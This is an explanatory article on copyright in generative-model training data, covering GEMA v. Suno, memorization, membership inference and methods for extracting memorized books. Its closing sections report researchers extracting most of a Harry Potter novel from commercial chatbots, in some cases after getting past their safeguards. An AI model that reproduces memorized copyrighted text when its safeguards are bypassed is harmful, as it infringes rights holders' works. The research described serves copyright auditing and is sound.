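# Copyright and the training data of generative models

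## What counts as copying in a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from examples to produce new text, images, video or music. ChatGPT uses one to write text, Stable Diffusion makes pictures, and Suno makes songs. Researchers often call both these systems and their output AIGC, short for AI-generated content. The examples come from a training set, which can contain billions of works. Many of these are unlicensed data, meaning copyrighted works that the developer used without the rights holder's permission.

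Authors, photo agencies, news publishers and music companies in the United States and Europe have sued developers for using their works as training data. The cases depend in part on how models work, because a developer can copy a work at several points between download and output, and the law does not treat them all alike.

### How training works

A generative model is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training* (pre-publication version, May 2025) explains how developers set them. (Even a final version would not bind the courts, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes in *SCOTUS ruling re-opens the door on the Copyright Office's AI training report* (2026).) The weights start out random, and the network produces nothing useful. The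 developer runs training examples through it, measures how far the results are from the correct ones, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training repeats this step a very large number of times.

A language model predicts the next token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. The Office uses the example of a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Training on it adjusts the model's weights to make "people" more probable after "There are few", then does the same for each later token in the passage. Another book in the training set may continue the same three words with "sights", and training on that book adjusts the weights to make "sights" more probable instead. Over many books, the weights come to reflect how English sentences tend to continue. The model writes by picking a probable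 next token, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

Models for other media work on similar principles. Some image models predict image tokens from a caption. Others, called diffusion models, train on captioned pictures with random noise added. The network learns to predict the noise so that the system can subtract it. After training, the system can turn pure noise into a new picture, guided by a caption. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025), by the computer scientist Sebastian Stober and the legal scholar Tim Dornis, describes music models that first turn sound into tokens with a neural audio codec, a compression program that is itself a trained network.

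### What training sets contain

The web is the largest source of training text. Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages, is the usual starting point, and scraped web material made up 82% of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3. Developers also want books, because editors have checked them and they cover many subjects at length. The Pile, a public collection that several developers have used, combines 22 datasets. One of these, Books3, holds 196,640 books from an unauthorized file-sharing source. Developers often describe their data as "publicly available", but the U.S. Copyright Office warns that the phrase may mean only that the material was on the internet.

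Image sets pair pictures with captions. The makers of LAION-5B, the best-known public set, started with 50 billion pairs and discarded about 90%. Stable Diffusion's developer told the Office that it trained on a filtered subset of two billion pairs. Music sets are smaller. Rightsify, a music licensing company, said a commercially viable model needs at least one million songs. Suno said in a US court filing, quoted by Stober and Dornis, that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, along with text descriptions.

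Before training, developers filter and clean this material, and some repeat the parts they value most. A model is more likely to retain a work that appears many times in its training data.

### What copyright protects

Copyright protects the particular way an author expresses something, but facts, ideas and styles are free for anyone to use. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this distinction with *Nash v. CBS*, a 1990 US case in which an author claimed that a television show had copied his research on the gangster John Dillinger. The court held that he could own his telling of the history, but not the facts and theories in it. The same rule lets anyone write a detective story or make Surrealist art. A ballad that a model generates in the style of a famous band therefore does not infringe copyright through its style alone,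 but it may infringe if it has the melody of one of the band's songs.

Each recorded song carries two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the sound recording. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings* defines the composition as the music with any accompanying words, and its authors are generally the composer and the lyricist. The sound recording is the fixed series of sounds, and its author is the performer, the record producer, or both. Owning one copyright gives no rights in the other. An audio file contains both works, so whoever downloads it copies both. A model that plays a known tune with new voices and instruments may copy the composition without reproducing any of the recorded sounds. An examiner who compares only waveforms could miss this copying, and the songwriter may have a strong claim even if the owner of the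 recording has none.

To establish infringement in the United States, a rights holder must show that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of the work. The copy need not be exact. Courts apply a test of substantial similarity to decide whether the defendant took enough of the protected expression. A file counts as a copy if a machine can play or display the work from it, even if a person cannot read the file unaided. The defendant is not liable if it had permission or a legal excuse, such as fair use in the United States or the exceptions for text and data mining in the European Union.

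### One song from download to output

On 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) decided *GEMA v. Suno*, a case about songs including "Forever Young", by Marian Gold, Bernhard Lloyd and Frank Mertens. GEMA is a German collecting society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, according to the German text of the judgment on Gesetze Bayern (2026), the Bavarian state's legal database. Its claim concerned compositions, not recordings. Suno is a US company whose service generates songs on request, and the case covered versions 3.5 and 4 of its music generator. The judgment is not yet final, but the facts make it possible to follow one song from start to finish.

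Suno took the song from YouTube. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* reports that the court found Suno had used "stream-ripping", which saves a stream as a file, and had bypassed the technical measure that YouTube uses to prevent downloads. This is hard to reconcile with Suno's statement in the US filing that it respected paywalls, passwords "and the like". The saved file in the training set is the first copy. Developers usually make several such copies, because they convert files to other formats, move them to faster storage and load them in batches during training. In the U.S. Copyright Office's view, deleting the files afterwards does not undo the copying. GEMA had no difficulty proving this stage, because Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the works. The German music site laut.de reports in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that Suno conceded using "Forever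 Young" in particular.

Training then turned the file into small changes to the weights. Whatever remains of the song there is the second possible copy. The Munich court held that the model had memorized the songs and that this was a reproduction in its own right. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to an MP3 or JPEG file, which also stores an approximate version of a work as numbers. A UK court had taken the opposite view of an image model. Whether the weights contain a copy has large practical consequences. If the weights contain a song, everyone who installs the model on another server also copies the song, as does everyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. In one month of 2025, users downloaded one version of Meta's Llama 3 more than six million times.

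The third place where copying can occur is the output, the new audio file that the service returns when a user types a request. GEMA told the court that it had documented outputs that partly matched the songs in melody, harmony and rhythm. Stober and Dornis point out that such an output can infringe even if the developer trained the model lawfully.

PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court banned Suno from copying the works for training in the United States, storing them in the model as parameters (another word for weights) and offering that model in Germany. The court also found that Suno had infringed through the outputs, and its orders cover altered versions of the songs. Offering a model to the public is a separate act rather than a fourth copy, and the court treated it as an infringement because of what the model contained.

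### Memorization and extraction

Researchers have two terms for the second and third places. Memorization means storing a particular training example in a model's weights, in a form from which someone can reproduce it. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorized example. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, treats memorization as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. Legal writing commonly uses a third term, regurgitation, for any output that reproduces training data nearly word for word, whether or not the user was trying to obtain it.

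The numbers that make up a language model can encode a specific sentence. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a test that Giorgio Franceschelli and colleagues ran on Llama 3 with Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Given "Colorless", the model assigned "green" a probability of 20%, and each word after that had a probability above 90%. The sentence is nonsense, so general knowledge of English is unlikely to explain those probabilities. The weights had taken on the pattern of this particular text, and a system that picks the most probable word each time will write it out.

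A model's weights are too small to store most of its training set. Stable Diffusion's weights take up about 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of the image set it was trained on takes up around 80,000 gigabytes. But even a small share of a huge training set can include many works. One study found that GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, had memorized at least 1% of the Pile, which contains over 200 million documents. Models memorize more when they are larger and when text is repeated in their training data.

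Researchers can't search a model's weights for a song as they would search a database, so they infer memorization from the model's outputs. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) states that regurgitation implies memorization. But a model may have memorized a work even if no tester has found a prompt that elicits it, so a failed extraction is only weak evidence that the work is absent. A successful extraction shows memorization only if the text came from the weights and not from the prompt. Cooper gives the simplest example of this problem, in which a prompt supplies the first line of a Harry Potter novel and a chatbot repeats it exactly as told, which is not evidence of memorization.

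Even sound evidence that a model has memorized text does not establish copyright infringement. Early experiments recovered memorized phone numbers from language models, but a phone number is a fact, and no one holds copyright in it. Extracting a protected work comes closer to infringement. Cooper and several co-authors extracted the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, more than 300 pages, nearly word for word from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B. The model had therefore memorized the book, but the researchers did not necessarily infringe by generating the text. US law may excuse a researcher who makes a copy for non-commercial analysis, even where a company that sold the same text would be liable.

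A model's output can also infringe copyright when the model hasn't memorized any particular file. Haviv and colleagues had an image model draw Super Mario in various poses and styles, and as far as they know, none of the pictures was in the training data. Copyright in a distinctive character covers more than any single drawing of it, so pictures like these can infringe even if a search for duplicates finds nothing.

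### From privacy to copyright

The mismatch arose because the techniques for extracting training data come from research on privacy and security, where the worry was that a model might reveal personal information. In 2019 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that language models could leak strings such as phone numbers and secret keys. Two years later Carlini and another group used short prompts to extract passages of training text, often 50 to more than 100 tokens long. By 2023 researchers were recovering copyrighted passages from commercial chatbots and near-identical copies of photographs from image models, and papers began to present such results as evidence about copyright. Haviv and colleagues observe that the Munich court relied heavily on computer science research when it ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics in November 2025, in a decision now under appeal.

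The methods for measuring memorization still reflect their origins in privacy research. Privacy researchers want to know whether a determined attacker can extract any training data, so they test the worst case and often start with knowledge of that data. Their results give a lower bound on what a model has memorized but are of little use for predicting what an ordinary user will see. The tests also count a leaked key as a success but would not count a redrawn cartoon character. Haviv and colleagues conclude that testers should concentrate on outputs and report how much they already knew. Cooper and Grimmelmann give memorization more legal weight, because in their view a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it.

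### The examiner's questions

Someone who has to decide whether a model infringes can work through these questions in order:

1. Which work is at issue, what in it is protected expression, and who owns the right? For a song, this means choosing between the composition and the recording, or claiming both.
2. Was the work in the training set? Suno conceded the point. Many developers do not publish their data, and then the examiner needs other evidence.
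3. Does the model reproduce the work, and can chance, the prompt or some other source explain the match?
4. Does the law treat the output, the weights or both as a copy?
5. Did the developer have permission, and if not, does a legal excuse cover each act of copying?

If the answer to the third question is no, the inquiry continues. A developer that downloaded a song without permission has copied it even if the model never reproduces any of it, so the examiner goes straight to the fifth question and applies it to the copy in the training set.

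## Finding out whether a work was in the training set

Anyone other than the developer must rely on what the developer discloses or on tests of the finished model. Disclosure is the stronger evidence, and in US lawsuits it often settles whether a work was used. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, observe that defendants in the US training cases concede that their training data contained copies and defend the copying as fair use. Tests matter more when a developer has disclosed nothing about a particular work. Reproducing a long passage nearly word for word is good evidence that a model was trained on it, but models reproduce few works this way, so statistical tests are used to look for weaker signs.

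### Admissions and leaks

A lawsuit can lead a developer to admit what kind of data it trained on and where it got it. In September 2026 Sony Music and Universal sued Suno again, this time over its newer models (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Suno filed its answer in a federal court in Massachusetts on 20 October. According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), which links to the filing, Suno admitted that it built its models by showing a program millions of sound recordings. It also admitted that it took training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free download tool. Suno denied that this was unlawful and said it did not know who owned the 60,202 recordings in the suit.

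Suno's admission covers the source and the tool but does not list any songs, so a label still has to connect each recording to the training set. It could show that the recording was on YouTube when Suno collected its data, and point to Suno's earlier statement that it used essentially all music files of reasonable quality on the open internet.

Other rights holders can also use an admission. The day after Suno filed its answer, the music publisher Reservoir sued it in California over 1,050 compositions. PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026) notes that the complaint cites one of Suno's answers.

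Leaks can reveal details that a company has not disclosed. In July 2026 the news site 404 Media reported on source code exposed in a hack of Suno. ArtistDirect's *Suno Hack Exposes Massive Scraping of YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* (2026) gives the amounts of audio recorded in the code: more than 113,000 hours from YouTube Music, 152,000 hours of tagged audio from YouTube, over 17,000 hours from the lyrics site Genius and more than 12,000 hours from the streaming service Deezer. Suno replied that the code was outdated and no longer in use. This does not rule out that the code supplied data for earlier models, which are the subject of the older lawsuits. The reported figures are totals by source, so they do not identify individual songs.

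### Published datasets

A rights holder can search a training dataset if it is public and the developer has named it. The Atlantic put a search tool for Books3 online in 2023, and the site Have I Been Trained? lets artists look for their pictures in LAION-5B.

A match shows that the work was in the dataset, but the examiner must still find out whether the developer used that dataset, which version it used and what it filtered out. Stable Diffusion's developer used only part of LAION-5B, so the model may not have been trained on a particular picture in the full set. LAION-5B consists of links and captions rather than image files, and a link may have stopped working before a developer tried to download the picture.

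Failing to find a work in a known dataset is weaker evidence than finding it. A novel missing from Books3 may still have entered the training data through another collection, or through web pages that quote it at length.

### The EU's training summaries

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks, to publish a summary of their training content. The duty also covers open-source models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what developers must report:

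| Type of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| All training data | One of three size bands for each medium (for audio: under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million hours, or more), and the latest date of collection |
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it, with a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether the developer has such licenses, and for which media |
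| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | The names of the crawlers, the period of collection, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for that medium. Small and medium-sized companies may list fewer domains, either the top 5% or the top 1,000, whichever is lower.

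Developers do not have to list individual works in the template. A photographer could learn that a developer had scraped a certain website, but not whether it had kept a certain photograph. The Commission recommends that developers answer rights holders' requests about domains that are not on the list, but does not require it. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the rules, will not check summaries work by work. The size bands are also very wide. The four totals from Suno's leaked code add up to about 294,000 hours, which would fall in the same band as a collection of 10,000 hours.

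It is unclear whether the developer of a music generator must provide a summary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb for which models are covered, based on how much computation was used in training and whether the model can generate language, images from text or video from text. Music is not on the list, but a model outside the rule may still be covered if it is general enough.

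The duty to publish a summary of training content took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while developers of older ones have until August 2027. Few developers complied at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found and assessed only five summaries published by 12 January 2026. The number rose after 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that grades the summaries, listed 80 of them. It also listed 46 models that in the lab's view should have a summary but do not, and Suno appears in neither list.

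Many of the published summaries are of little help to rights holders. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most developers said they used Common Crawl but did not say which version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Small open developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative later earned the best grades. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

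The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that EU officials asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted developers that had not published a summary.

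California also requires developers to post a summary of their training data. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic described the data broadly and did not give details of particular datasets.

### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given example was in a model's training set. Most versions use the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the example. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so an unusually low loss may be a sign that the work was among them. For a text of n tokens,

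loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where each p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct token, given the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 1% adds about 4.6. The simplest test sets a threshold and flags every text whose loss falls below it. Anyone can calculate the loss for an open-weight model, but a commercial service may not reveal the probabilities.

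A single threshold works poorly because some texts are easy to predict. A song lyric full of stock phrases can have a low loss even if the model never trained on it, while a difficult poem from the training set can have a high one. Reference models help correct for this. The examiner trains many models, some with the work in their training data and some without it, and records each model's loss on the work. This gives two ranges of losses, and the examiner calculates which one better fits the suspect model:

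ratio = probability of the observed loss if the work was in the training set / probability of the observed loss if it was not

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced a test called LiRA, short for Likelihood Ratio Attack, in which a high ratio points to a work having been in the training set. It was ten times as powerful as earlier tests when very few false positives were allowed. They argued against judging such tests by average accuracy, because a test can score fairly well on average without identifying any single work with confidence. They recommended measuring how many training examples a test catches while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of examples outside the training set. Most earlier tests did badly by that standard.

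### Why early results looked better than they were

To measure a test's accuracy, researchers need some works that were in the training set and some that were not. For large language models, several teams compared texts from before the model's cutoff date, when the developer stopped collecting data, with texts from after it. The tests often separated the two sets of texts well.

Later work traced much of this success to differences in the texts' dates. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, illustrate this by comparing texts from before 2017 with texts from after 2022. The newer texts mention events from 2023, such as a Chinese balloon over North America. A program can sort the two groups by such details without using the model. The newer texts may also be harder for a model to predict simply because they cover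 unfamiliar events. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which the tests became largely ineffective once researchers removed these differences.

One remedy is to compare works published closer together in time. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues compared scientific papers posted in the month before the cutoff date of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, with papers posted in the month after. Simple programs could not tell the two groups apart by their text, so the comparison was fairer. But this method can only test works published shortly before the cutoff. The developer may also have collected papers from that source much earlier, in which case none of the supposed training papers was in the training set. Some developers also add newer data after the official cutoff.

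Reference models remain the strongest approach, but they are expensive to train. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA on language models with up to one billion weights, using reference models they trained themselves. In realistic settings, the test ranked a random training text above a random text from outside the training set less than 70% of the time, where guessing would do so half the time. Many verdicts on individual texts also changed when the researchers repeated the training with different random choices. Leading commercial models are far larger, and an outside examiner could not afford to train dozens of copies of one.

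### What a positive result means

Even a low rate of false positives can produce many wrong accusations. Suppose a music company tests 10,000 songs, and the developer used 1,000 of them for training. The test catches 10% of those 1,000 songs and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,000. It produces 100 correct flags and 90 false ones, and it misses 900 songs. A flagged song has only about a 53% chance of having been in the training set.

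That might be just enough for a US civil case, where a claimant generally has to show that a fact is more likely than not. But the figure depends on how many of the songs the developer used, which the music company does not know. If the developer had used only 100 of the 10,000 songs, the same test would produce 10 correct flags and 99 false ones, so a flagged song would have a 9% chance of having been in the training set. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2020) argues more generally that false alarms matter most when most of the examples were never in the training set.

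With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test in the original example would wrongly flag only nine songs, and 92% of its flags would be correct. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that limits the expected share of flags that are false, which is the figure a music company needs. The method can be added to existing tests. Like them, it needs an estimate of how works outside the training set would score, which is hard to obtain for a commercial model.

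Tests also often flag examples that were not in the training set but closely resemble one that was, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They describe a trial in which an auditor presents test results to a judge, and the accused company discredits them by showing how often the test fails on such examples. In a music case, these might be a cover version or another recording of the same song.

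### Testing many works together

A rights holder with a large catalog can look for an effect of training that is too small to detect in a single work. Suppose training shifts a typical song's test score by a tenth of the normal variation between songs. If the owner compares 1,000 published songs with 1,000 similar unpublished ones, random variation mostly cancels out, and the difference between the two averages is more than twice its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance would move it.

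Pratyush Maini and colleagues developed dataset inference for language models in 2024. The copyright owner supplies published texts that the developer may have used and comparable texts that it cannot have used, such as unpublished drafts. The method computes many scores for each text that may indicate whether the model was trained on it. It uses part of the data to learn which scores are informative, then tests whether the two groups differ in the rest. On subsets of the Pile, it distinguished training data from held-out data with p-values below 0.1 and no false positives. A p-value of 0.1 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 10% of the time, which is a fairly lenient standard for a legal accusation.

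CDI, short for Copyrighted Data Identification, applies the same idea to diffusion models. Jan Dubiński and colleagues found that existing tests could not reliably identify individual training images in large models. CDI combines the results for a whole collection, which let them tell with more than 99% confidence whether a developer had trained on it, in some cases with as few as 70 images.

These figures hold only if the published and unpublished works are alike in every respect that affects the scores. Combining many works reduces random error but not a consistent difference between the groups. A final newspaper article is usually more polished than its drafts, and a model may predict it better for that reason alone.

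### The dispute over false positives

Zhang and colleagues argue that no membership test can prove that a developer trained a commercial model on an ordinary work. Proof would require knowing the test's false-positive rate, which they define as how often the test would flag that work if the developer had trained the same model without it. To measure this rate, an examiner would have to train the model many times on everything except that work, and outsiders do not have the data or the money to do so.

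Testing other works on the existing model does not show how often a test would wrongly flag a particular work. Zhang and colleagues imagine a work on which half of all possible models would show a low loss by chance, even without having trained on it, while every other work outside the training set always shows a high loss. A test that flags low losses would wrongly flag this work half the time, but an examiner who checked the test on the other works would measure a false-positive rate of zero.

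Comparing a published work with unpublished alternatives avoids this problem but creates another, because publication changes what other people write. Suppose J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. Suppose also that a developer removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data but keeps reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles. The model will still assign the real text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, so the comparison would suggest that the developer had trained on the books when it had not. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarize a novel does not show that the novel was in its training set.

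Researchers can measure a membership test's errors directly on open models whose training data is known, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the results may not carry over to a model trained on different data. Comparing works from just before and just after a model's training cutoff reduces one source of error, but only for recent works. A membership test can still help a rights holder decide which works to investigate or what records to request from the developer, since neither requires proof.

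### Planting marker texts

Rights holders can avoid the problem of false positives by preparing before publication. A news site could generate 1,000 random strings of characters, hide one chosen at random in the code of an article's web page, and keep the other 999 private. An examiner later ranks all 1,000 strings from the model's lowest loss to its highest. If the developer never collected the page, the published string is no more likely than any other to rank in the first ten, so the chance that it does is at most 1%.

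If the owner chooses one string at random from N candidates and the examiner counts any rank in the top k as a positive result, the false-positive rate is at most k/N. This holds for any model, without retraining, as long as publishing the string did not influence other material in the training set. A meaningless string that human readers never see is likely to meet this condition. Zhang and colleagues also accept statistical watermarks in text and the extraction of long passages as sound evidence of training.

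In 2024, Meeus and colleagues tested a related idea they called copyright traps. They inserted made-up sequences into books and trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights on those books. Even sequences that appeared 100 times were undetectable unless they were long. Detection of 100-token sequences that appeared 1,000 times scored 0.75 on the same scale from guessing to perfect. Zhang and colleagues note that this study did not use the ranking method and so did not establish a limit on false positives.

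Having to repeat a trap so many times is a practical weakness. Developers often remove duplicate text before training, which may delete the traps, and 1,000 copies of a nonsense passage would spoil a book unless the publisher could hide them from readers. Traps also cannot help if a developer collected its copy of the work before the owner planted them.

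## Extracting text from language models and ruling out false matches

A whole page of a novel in a model's output is strong evidence of memorization, but five matching words in a row are much weaker evidence because a model that writes good English will sometimes produce an author's phrasing by chance. Researchers therefore count only matches above a minimum length. In 2026, a dispute arose over a study that counted much shorter matches, after people preparing copyright lawsuits became interested in citing it.

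### The standard test

The tester takes a 100-token passage from a work in the training set and prompts the model with the first 50 tokens, called the prefix. If the next 50 tokens the model generates are identical to the rest of the passage, called the suffix, the tester counts the passage as extracted. Many developers publish results from this kind of test when they release a model, as Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) note in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*.

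Cooper describes 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the field's standard minimum for claiming that a match shows memorization. Each extra word multiplies the ways a passage could have continued, so the chance of a coincidental match falls quickly with length. If a model gave every correct token a 10% chance, it would produce a particular run of five tokens once in 100,000 tries and a particular run of 50 once in 10⁵⁰ tries. With this minimum, testers miss some shorter passages that a model has memorized. Researchers generally accept this because they consider a false claim of memorization the more serious error.

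Some long matches are also uninformative. A model can count from 1 to 100 without having memorized any particular text. An earlier study extracted an alphabetical list of US states from ChatGPT, and Cooper and colleagues point out that this is no evidence that ChatGPT has memorized a plaintiff's book. If a model reproduces a Bible verse that a novel quotes, it probably learned the verse elsewhere. The tester must check that the prompt didn't supply the matching words.

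A negative control measures how often a test produces false matches. The tester runs the same procedure on works that the model cannot have seen, such as books published after the developer stopped collecting data, so every match is a false positive. Cooper mentions a weaker alternative, testing the same book on another model that was not trained on it, but such a model is hard to find for a famous book. Controls matter most when a test counts short or inexact matches.

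### The probability of extracting a passage

Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a memorized passage on one try and something else on the next. A yes-or-no test hides this. Jamie Hayes and colleagues proposed calculating the probability of the passage instead, a method known as probabilistic extraction. For a suffix of k tokens,

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

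where each factor is the probability that the model assigns to the correct token, given the prefix and the correct tokens before it. These are the same probabilities that go into the loss used in membership inference, so p also equals e^(−k × loss), with the loss averaged over the suffix. With an open-weight model, the tester can calculate p without generating any text.

If someone runs the prompt n times, the chance that the passage never appears is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

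1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to one half gives the number of tries needed for an even chance, n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p). The table gives n for passages in which every token has the same probability.

| Probability of each token | Length of passage | Chance in one try | Tries for at least an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 tokens | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 50 tokens | 0.005 | about 135 |
| 0.90 | 100 tokens | 0.00003 | about 26,000 |
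| 0.50 | 50 tokens | 10⁻¹⁵ | about 800 trillion |

If a model has a 0.5% chance of generating a passage from the right prefix, an ordinary user would rarely see the passage, even after typing that prefix exactly. But 0.5% is far too high for a coincidence, so it is good evidence that the model memorized the passage. A lawyer can therefore use low probabilities to argue that the weights contain a book, but they would be little help in arguing that customers receive copies of it.

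Cooper and colleagues disregarded any passage that the model had less than a 0.01% chance of generating. For a 50-token passage, that cutoff corresponds to an average probability of about 83% per token. They consider this cutoff conservative and leave open how low a probability could still matter in a copyright case.

The result depends on the sampling settings. In these experiments, the system chose each token from the 40 most probable at that step, so it could not produce a passage containing even one token ranked below the top 40. The calculation also counts only exact reproduction, so a model that always changed one comma would score close to zero even though its output would be nearly identical to the original.

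The researchers illustrate the method with a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* that calls Tom and Daisy careless people. Llama 1 30B, an early open-weight model from Meta, had a 35% chance of completing it exactly, so it would need about three tries on average. The larger Llama 1 65B had a 21% chance. Microsoft's Phi 4, trained mostly on synthetic text, would need more than 62 tries on average.

### Fifty books in open-weight models

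Cooper and colleagues applied the method to 50 books from Books3 and 17 open-weight models. They chose the books by hand, so the results do not show what share of all books models memorize. Some of the books are by plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a US case about the training of Llama, and others are bestsellers or academic works.

The researchers tested 100-token passages from each book, starting a new one every ten characters. *The Great Gatsby* required about 27,000 tests. They then calculated how much of each book the model could reproduce at or above a given probability. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the plaintiff the Meta case is named after.

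| Model | Book | Chance of 50% or more | Chance of 10% or more | Chance of 1% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 43.26% | 75.44% | 90.89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 4.40% | 15.00% | 25.48% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.40% |
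| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.26% | 0.32% | 0.34% |

Llama 3.1 70B had also memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. That model and Llama 3 70B had memorized far more than any other model in the study. DeepSeek V1 67B, which is about the same size, yielded only short fragments of *Harry Potter*, while Qwen 2.5 72B had memorized separate stretches of *1984*. Most of the 50 books showed little memorization in any model, including most of those by the Kadrey plaintiffs. Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* was an exception, as Llama 2 70B had memorized fragments of it.

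These differences limit what anyone can infer from an average. A model might reproduce very little of Books3 overall and still contain a whole novel, so a plaintiff needs results for its own book and for the model at issue in its suit. A failed extraction also doesn't show that a developer didn't train on a book. Pythia's training set, the Pile, includes *Harry Potter*, yet the model had memorized almost none of it.

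Every test behind the 91% figure for *Harry Potter* began with 50 tokens of the real text, so the figure does not mean that a reader could obtain the book this way without already owning it. To extract the whole book, the researchers instead gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first 60 tokens of chapter one, then repeatedly fed its own output back as the next prompt. When the model stopped at the end of a chapter, they inserted the next chapter's heading.

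The researchers found settings that worked within nine attempts. The output scored 0.992 on a word-by-word similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. Most differences were in formatting, and a few were in spelling, such as "Mom" for "Mum". Their method of choosing tokens has no random element, so anyone who repeats the experiment should get the same text.

### Books from commercial chatbots

Companies that sell access to a model usually add safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text, and customers cannot inspect the weights. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more until the model refused or reached an ending, or until they had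 made a set number of requests.

They then measured how much of the book appeared in the output, counting only long stretches that matched nearly word for word. The best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Did the researchers have to get past safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
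| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

GPT-4.1 needed about 20 times as many attempts as Claude before it complied, and it refused to continue after the first chapter. Gemini and Grok continued the text when asked, without any attempt to bypass their safeguards.

*Harry Potter* was unusually easy to extract. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized, yet most of their experiments extracted 10% of a book or less. They tried eleven books still in copyright and extracted almost the entire text of two, both from Claude.

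The researchers also caution against using the figures to rank the models. Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differ between models because the researchers chose those that extracted the most text from each. They do not claim to have found the maximum for any model, and they list monetary cost as a limitation.

The researchers told the four companies about their results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing them. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. When the waiting period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The results apply to those 2025 models, and an examiner would have to test a newer model separately.

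### The claim that models reproduce 85 to 90% of a book

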